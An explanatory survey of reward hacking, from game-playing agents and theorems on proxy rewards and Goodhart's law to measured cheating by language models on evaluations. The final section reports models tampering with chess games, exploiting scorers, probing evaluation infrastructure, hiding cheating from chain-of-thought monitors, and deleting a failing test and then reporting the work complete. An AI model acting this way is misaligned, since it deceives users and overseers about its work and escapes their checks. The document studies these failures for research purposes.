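Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI presented in 2022, raced against people in the PlayStation driving game Gran Turismo. Dharna and colleagues list it among the agents that outperformed top professionals. Its reward encouraged progress around the track and overtaking, which help a car finish first. Racing drivers also have to avoid unfair contact, such as ramming the car in front or pushing a rival off the road. An agent rewarded only for getting ahead has no reason to avoid a collision that slows its rival more than itself.

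Sony's researchers therefore had to build good conduct into the reward. They penalised every collision, regardless of fault, and added further penalties for hitting another car from behind and for other unsporting contact. Human stewards decide such cases partly by judging who was to blame, which is hard to express as a formula. Penalising every collision avoids that judgment but also punishes a driver hit by someone else.

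The size of the penalties is also hard to choose. If they are too small, the agent still gains by ramming other cars, and if they are too large, it may be too timid to overtake. Race results can show that an agent has become too timid, but not that it has become too aggressive, because a driver who pushes others off the road may still finish first. Someone who knows the sport has to watch the race and judge whether the driving was fair.

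## 2017–2026: theorems and controlled experiments on proxy rewards

Individual cases of surprising agent behavior show that proxies can fail, but not when or how often. To study this more generally, researchers have proved theorems about when two reward functions can disagree. They have also run experiments where they define both the proxy and the true reward, train an agent on the proxy, and measure how the true reward changes.

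### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper lists four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them. Each variant has a counterpart in games.

In the regressional variant, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Similarly, the evolution strategy that played Q\*bert selected partly for luck when it kept the 50 network copies with the highest scores after one game each. In the extremal variant, optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The CoastRunners score probably tracked racing skill among boats that stayed on the course,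 but it did not measure the skill of OpenAI's boat, which never left the lagoon.

In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal usually occur together, but producing the proxy doesn't bring about the goal. A NetHack player who sees the Oracle has normally travelled to her, but the agent that ate a hallucinogen saw her likeness without travelling. In the adversarial variant, somebody deliberately exploits the proxy, as attackers did when they steered KataGo into positions it wrongly evaluated as safe.

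A designer can reduce the effect of luck by playing more games before choosing a winner. But extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because the behaviour changes sharply and earlier results give little warning. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their experiments on reward models, since their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

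El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage from optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount. When the tail is long, optimising the proxy heavily can become useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

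Suppose a designer tests a million policies whose true values mostly lie between −3 and 3, and whose scores contain errors of about the same size. The policy with the top score is probably a good one. But if one policy in ten thousand triggers a glitch worth 1,000 points, the top hundred policies will all be ones that trigger it. On average they will be no better at the game than the rest, and they will be worse if the glitch also stops them from playing properly.

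### When a proxy can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Joar Skalse and three colleagues, contains the best-known theorem on the subject. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

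A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never increase the expected proxy return while reducing the expected true return. Ties are allowed, so two policies can have the same expected proxy return even when the designers prefer one of them.

Two kinds of proxy satisfy this definition. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it can't mislead anyone but is also useless. An equivalent reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem is that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of policies contains an open set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A set of policies is open if, for every policy in it, the set also includes all policies with slightly different action probabilities.

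The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, because that set contains an open set. It also covers the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, however small, and the set of all policies that give one action in each state a probability of at least, say, 99%.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the policy is expected to visit each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. The weights are the rewards. If a policy can trade a little of one kind of visit for a little of another, any difference between the proxy weights and the true weights allows a trade that raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

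In the racing game, suppose the designers value a finish at 10 and a target at 0, while the proxy gives 10 for a finish and 1 for a target. Without discounting, a car that finishes one fewer race in every hundred but hits 20 more targets over those hundred races lowers its true return by 0.1 per race and raises its proxy return by 0.1. To rule out every such trade-off, the proxy must give outcomes the same relative weights as the true reward, apart from differences that no policy can affect. Potential-based shaping adds only a difference of this kind, so a shaped version of the true reward is unhackable. The paper's abstract overlooks such cases when it states that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

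### Restricting the policies

Useful proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that in this case, for any reward function, there is a non-trivial, non-equivalent reward function that is unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. This condition excludes only unusual cases.

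One such finite set is the set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For example, suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no combination of rooms gets a higher proxy return than another while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic gets a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

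Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act randomly. Suppose it cleans the attic with a one-in-ten chance each day and otherwise does nothing. It then averages 0.1 per day under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below the robot that is idle nine days in ten.

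The theorem establishes only that there are two policies the proxy ranks in the wrong order. It doesn't show that every useful proxy will be hacked, as people sometimes assume, because training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They point out, for instance, that policies with a low proxy return and a very high true return count against a proxy. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, so missing that policy is no great danger.

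The racing car at a discount factor of 0.9 shows the difference. Its reward is hackable because circling forever has a return of 2.7, while finishing half the races and standing still in the others has a return of about 1.7, although the designers would prefer the second policy. Yet the policy with the highest return finishes every race. Any policy whose return is within 0.1 of the highest must finish at least 87% of its races, because an unfinished race returns at most 2.7. Some pairs of these near-optimal policies are still ranked wrongly, as the theorem requires, but the designers would accept any of them.

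*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theorem to agents that train inside a learned simulation, as the Doom agent did. In this case the reward is fixed and the simulation stands in for the real game. If the set of policies contains an open set, and the simulation and the real game give different, nontrivial rankings of the policies, there are always two policies that the rankings put in opposite orders. Unlike with rewards, restricting training to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe imperfect simulation exists.

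A bound on the size of the disagreement is more useful in practice. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulation's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$ (measured as total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event). Then the simulation and the real game can't disagree about two policies by more than 1 each, in opposite directions, as long as

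$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

An agent that plans further ahead needs a far more accurate simulation, because small prediction errors accumulate over a long game. Errors of up to 1.2% are acceptable at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only up to about 0.01% at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Stronger agents and sudden shifts

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the harm from a bad proxy changes as agents become more capable. They used four simulated environments: motorway traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They wrote nine proxies with three kinds of error. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as average speed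 instead of commuting time. One measured the right quantity in too small an area.

Their main experiment varied the size of the policy's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand in most cases.

| Environment | Error in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
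| Traffic | Speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, a self-driving car had to join a busy motorway from a slip road, and the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never got to work. A designer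 extrapolating from the smaller networks would have expected a gradual change and missed the sudden one.

In Riverraid, the true reward did not fall under either proxy as networks grew. In one version, the researchers rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the normal game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and they still scored points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which let them survive without flying anywhere.

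Training time, the precision of actions and the accuracy of observations are also measures of an agent's capability. With the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although increasing the network size had not lowered it. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues varied the precision of the agent's actions by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. More accurate information about infections had a similar but small effect in the COVID-19 simulation.

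In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation across an agent's games. The correlation was weaker after training but usually still high, so a strong correlation between a proxy and the goal does not show that the proxy is safe to optimise.

The researchers chose the nine proxies with this kind of failure in mind, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often proxies fail in general. Whether the diabetes case counts as a failure also depends on whose goal is treated as the true one. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers scored them from the viewpoint of a patient who wanted the lowest expected cost, but a doctor might have called the same result a success.

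Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, moderately good policy. Each method they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. Each policy's visit counts define a point in space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces and a deterministic policy at each corner. Every reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The paper measures how much two rewards disagree by the angle between their directions, after removing the parts that no policy can affect. An angle of zero means the rewards are equivalent.

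Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. As long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the shape and can't go past it, because no policy can have the visit counts beyond it. Training then moves the policy along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may point away from the true reward.

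Suppose we describe a driving policy by how many finishes and target hits it achieves in a day. The proxy gives one point for each finish and each hit, while the designers care only about finishes. These two rewards are 45 degrees apart. A policy can achieve at most 12 hits, and its finishes plus half its hits can't exceed 9.

| Stage of training | Target hits | Finishes | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
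| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The policy reaches the limit | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| End | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Up to the limit, a car gets more hits and more finishes as it learns to drive. After that, for every two extra hits there is one fewer finish, but the proxy reward still rises. The number of finishes peaks at 6 and then falls to 3.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designers first choose an angle $\theta$ that they believe is at least as large as the true angle between the rewards. If a training step changes the visit counts from $\eta$ to $\eta'$ and the proxy return from $J$ to $J'$, they stop when

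$$\frac{J' - J}{\lVert \eta' - \eta \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector, which is also the fastest possible gain per unit of distance. In the example, the proxy gains at the full rate up to the limit and then at 32% of it. With $\theta$ set to 45 degrees, the threshold is 71%, so training stops at 6 finishes. If the designers had been too confident and set $\theta$ to 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 26%, and training would have continued until only 3 finishes were left.

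The rule is deliberately pessimistic and stops as soon as any reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy would begin to fall, even if performance on the designers' real goal would keep improving. If they had cared only about target hits, which are also 45 degrees from the proxy, the rule would have stopped at the same point and given up 6 of the 12 possible hits.

The researchers tested this on small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and randomly generated processes with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them in different proportions to produce proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The fall was less severe when agents discounted the future more heavily. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case but lost an average of 10% to 44%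 of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, and people don't choose rewards at random. A designer may pick a proxy that is much better than a random one, or one with a loophole that random sampling would rarely produce. The rule also needs a reliable estimate of $\theta$, which researchers could get by having experts judge some behaviour directly.

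### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that "unhackable" is too strict a standard because almost no reward in use meets it. They also argue that a failure should not count as reward hacking if the proxy was never related to the goal. They therefore define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the behaviour of people or of an existing system. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

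This explains how Pan and colleagues' proxies could look good and still fail. A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour provides no information about states that ordinary behaviour never reaches, and a trained agent may spend nearly all its time in such states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

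where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the shares of time that the new and the reference policy spend in each state and action. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ adds up the squared differences between these shares, each divided by the reference policy's share. If the correlation is perfect, $\lambda$ is zero and there is no penalty.

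Dividing by the reference share makes the penalty large for moving into unfamiliar states. Suppose human players of the boat race spend 1% of their time in the lagoon. For a policy that spends 50% of its time there, the square root is about 4.9. If people already spent half their time there, raising the share by the same 49 points would give only about 1.0. Entering a state that the reference policy never visits makes the penalty infinite. A penalty on unusual actions alone could miss the problem, because one unusual turn can take a boat into the lagoon, after which its actions may all look like ordinary steering.

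Under this definition, whether behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of reference policy. The boat in the lagoon raced badly compared with human players, but perhaps no worse than a boat steered at random, which would also rarely finish. A poor reference policy makes it easy for an agent to avoid being classed as reward hacking, and it also keeps the agent close to poor behaviour.

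Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to maximise its lowest return across these functions. The resulting objective has the same form as the earlier one, except for two changes to the penalty. It doesn't penalise the part of a departure from the reference policy that follows directly from seeking the proxy reward. It also scales the penalty by $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which increases much faster than the earlier weight as the correlation weakens. With a standardised proxy, the new weight rises from 0.48 at $r = 0.9$ to 9.9 at $r = 0.1$, while the earlier weight rises from 0.44 to 0.99.

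Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the resulting policy improves the true return over the reference policy, provided that it visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits. In five environments, their agents did better than the earlier method under the worst reward. They also earned higher and steadier average rewards across a range of correlations, which is more informative because the agents were trained to do well under the worst reward.

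A designer who already knows the exploit can use a more precise penalty. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt, where a robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. A sensor gives the robot a proxy reward for either. Trained on this reward with potential-based shaping, the robot hid two patches and delivered none. Osei then penalised every patch hidden or still being carried at the end. In this environment, the number of such patches is exactly the difference between the proxy and true returns, so a strict limit on it would guarantee a minimum true return for any given proxy return.

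With the penalty, the agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because this agent also trained for 800 games instead of 500, and half of its training examples came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's performance declined towards that of the agent without the penalty.

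### The coin at the end of the level

All these methods address a reward that differs from the true objective. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then placed it elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

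An agent that ignores the coin in *CoinRun* will sometimes run into it anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often, using 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. Their trained agent collected it in 59.1% of levels, and a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.5%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin still in view behind it.

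Running right and heading for the end wall would look the same in training. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. A second network in the agent, used in training to estimate future reward, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies for the reward, although the reward itself was correct.

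In a similar test, agents that learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another, agents that learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered, so whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

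In another maze, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys, including ones it could never use, before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

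Langosco and colleagues distinguished agents with a wrong goal from agents that simply fail by testing whether an agent's path is better predicted by assuming it is pursuing some goal or by assuming it is following a fixed program with no goal. On a small grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a policy that walked to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, compared with about 7% for a policy that got stuck after starting from a new position. The calculation required a list of every possible goal, which is easy to write for a grid but impractical for most games.

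### Watching the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an unplanned shortcut in Pong. The computer-controlled opponent always follows the ball's height with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. An agent can play well by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignoring the ball.

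The researchers discovered this with agents whose decisions people can read as a series of simple tests, such as whether the vertical distance between the two paddles exceeds some value. They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both their agents and ordinary neural-network agents fell to about the level of random play. A common method of explaining neural networks had not revealed the problem, because it highlighted the ball and both paddles as important without showing how the agent used them.

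This fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation less well than CoinRun does, because with the opponent hidden the agent stops playing competently rather than skilfully doing something else. Still, both failures happened because two things coincided throughout training and the agent relied on the wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents consistently fail on simplified versions of the games they trained on, though people adapt to the changes easily, and attributes this to similar shortcuts.

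Delfosse and colleagues fixed the Pong agent by retraining it with the opponent removed from its input. It then played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. They also describe a bad reward in Kangaroo, another Atari game. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but she earns more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. When they added a reward based on the distance to the joey, the agent completed the level. Neither fix would have worked in the other game, because Kangaroo's reward favored the wrong behavior, while the Pong agent was tracking the wrong moving object.

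### Why better rewards don't help

The remedies for bad rewards have nothing to correct in CoinRun, because the training reward matches the true reward. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, which already collects the coin. The angle between the two rewards is zero, so Karwowski and colleagues' rule never stops training early. Their correlation is perfect, so Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty has a weight of zero. Even if the designers imposed a penalty, a reference policy trained on the same levels would also run to the right. People who compared clips from those levels would see the agent reach the coin every time and approve.

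Varying the training levels helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of levels, agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find it wherever it was placed. The cheese maze needed more variety, and agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

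Armstrong and colleagues instead had the agent explore 50 of the changed levels without any reward and form two hypotheses, that it had earned reward before by reaching the end or by touching the coin. One answer from a person was enough to choose between them. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued both hypotheses equally, with no human answer. The researchers' company owns the method and has not made its details public, so others can't easily check how well it would work with more than two plausible goals.

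The CoinRun researchers had created the ambiguity themselves, so they knew that they had to move the coin. Larger environments contain many more chance correlations, and small experiments can't show which ones an agent will rely on or how many a designer would have to vary. Pong has only three moving objects, yet researchers trained agents on it for about a decade before Delfosse and colleagues reported the shortcut.

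## 2024–2026: language models that play games and are graded by tests

Most agents in the earlier cases learned their task from rewards alone, so the CoastRunners agent had no information that people wanted it to finish the race. A large language model has already learned to predict enormous amounts of human text, including rule books and arguments about cheating, and its users describe the task to it in words. Since late 2024, researchers have nevertheless recorded many cases of such models getting high scores in ways nobody wanted. In some, the model answered, when asked, that its method went against the user's intention.

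### The instruction and the training reward

After learning from text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a verifiable reward, which is computed by an automatic check. For example, a program might earn 1 if it passes a set of unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. These tests run the code and compare its output with the expected answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. Reasoning models, which write out a long "chain of thought" before answering, get much of their skill from this kind of training.

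Tests provide an exact check, but passing them is still a proxy for writing a correct program. Suppose that on a hard problem, 2% of a model's attempts are programs that merely recognise the test cases and return the expected answers. These pass 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass 1% of the time. The programs that recognise the tests would then make up about 65% of all passing attempts, so a model that learned by imitating its passing attempts would go from writing them 2% of the time to about 65% in one round. On an easier problem, where honest attempts pass half the time, the share would rise only to 3.5%. The US standards agency NIST warns developers to design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

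Developers and users now specify the goal in two stages, first through the training reward and later through the instructions given when someone uses the model. Normally no reward depends on how the model responds to those instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, stresses in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that its tests give the model no reward, and treats cheating on them as evidence of what earned reward in training. Such cheating combines two older failures. The training reward could be exploited, as in CoastRunners, and the model repeats the resulting behaviour when that reward is absent, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right.

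*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, trained assumptions into OpenAI's reasoning model o3 about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and this preference grew as its training progressed.

### Chess against a stronger engine

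AlphaZero could win at chess only by playing well, whereas a language model usually plays through a computer on which it can also run commands and change files. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that reasoning models asked to beat a strong chess engine sometimes tampered with the game instead of winning on the board. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 among the models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the result as a demonstration in a single toy setting, so the result gives little idea of how common such behaviour is elsewhere.

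In a later chess test, a language model could take a milder shortcut by running the engine Stockfish itself and copying its moves. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays one game as White against a strong engine. The instructions say that the test measures "your ability to play chess" and that only a win scores. The model copied Stockfish's moves in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned Stockfish in its final report.

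Hoang then changed the wording to "your own ability" and linked it to a definition of performing a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The new text did not forbid engines. In each of five games, the model read the definition first, never used the engine, and lost. To find a shorter wording that worked, Hoang tried 41 versions in three games each and then tested the five most promising in ten new games.

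| Wording | Games in which the model used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" (original) | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| Definition shortened to "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition shortened to "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking a stated one. He accepts that a test of chess ability implies that the model should choose its own moves. Brendan Long replied that Hoang could try every phrasing and see which one worked, but that someone using a model for practical work has to know in advance that it will do what they meant.

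The results don't show whether the model was cheating. It would have stopped using the engine once "your ability" was defined if it had misunderstood the phrase, but also if it had understood the intention and given it little weight until the instructions made it explicit. The model didn't mention the engine, which is slightly suspicious, though the instructions didn't ask it to describe its methods. Asking the model before the game whether the wording permits an engine would give better evidence.

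The scoring rule is flawed under either interpretation. With "your own reasoning", the model won one game and lost nine, so playing as the test's designer intended was almost certain to score zero. The win rate also didn't show who had chosen the moves, as with the StarCraft agents that let the built-in AI fight for them.

### Measured rates, and what instructions change

How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run. When asked to write a fast program in one example, o3 wrote one that fetched the answer the scorer had already computed and interfered with the timing. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole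 scoring program there, but the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

After o3 planned the timing exploit, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. The evidence of awareness is mixed, since on some other tasks o3 consistently answered that its actions were what the user wanted. People METR paid based on their scores hardly ever cheated in these ways, although they had easier options, such as starting the clock late.

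METR also added various instructions to one of the tasks and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The gap between 80% and 70% is two runs out of 20, which could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit, but it does show that a plain request was not enough to stop o3 on this task.

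Instructions had more effect in a larger study a year later. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under those instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. The strictest prompt differed from METR's in naming particular actions rather than making general appeals, but the models were also newer.

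When models were given no warning, 37.1% of the passes Kouremetis recorded involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. A buyer comparing models by pass rate would therefore have been measuring both skill and willingness to take shortcuts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tasks in which models had to break into simulated systems and find a hidden string, under rules that defined which systems they could attack. AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Constantin (2026) covered the results in July in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rates come from The Decoder's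 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because a language model searched the records for cheating and may have missed some. One task was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert.

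Asking the models afterwards was a poor way to detect the cheating, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the chain of thought was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. But in Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits came with an explicit written justification, which often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. A monitor that reads the reasoning will catch many cases, but the number depends on the model and the task.

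Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring or review, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then reported the work as complete.

### Whether abler models cheat more

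Thaman's benchmark gives models realistic jobs, such as searching logs or running a series of data-processing steps, that they can do honestly or by taking a shortcut. Exploit rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison for R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training on text but an exploit rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training was reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

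Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that exploit rates rose after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared four pairs of models, one from before this training and one from after, and found increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on programming tasks and 43% on other tasks. In one non-programming task, a model handled customer service and had to share a link where customers could rate it. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. Some of the measured increase in exploit rates reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to reach the exploit.

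The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero lists a study by the coding-tool company Cursor in which more capable models usually cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, with Claude models as the exception, while *SpecBench* found that more capable models cheated less. METR recorded more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, so much that it did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's abilities. AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that the details of training matter as well as ability.

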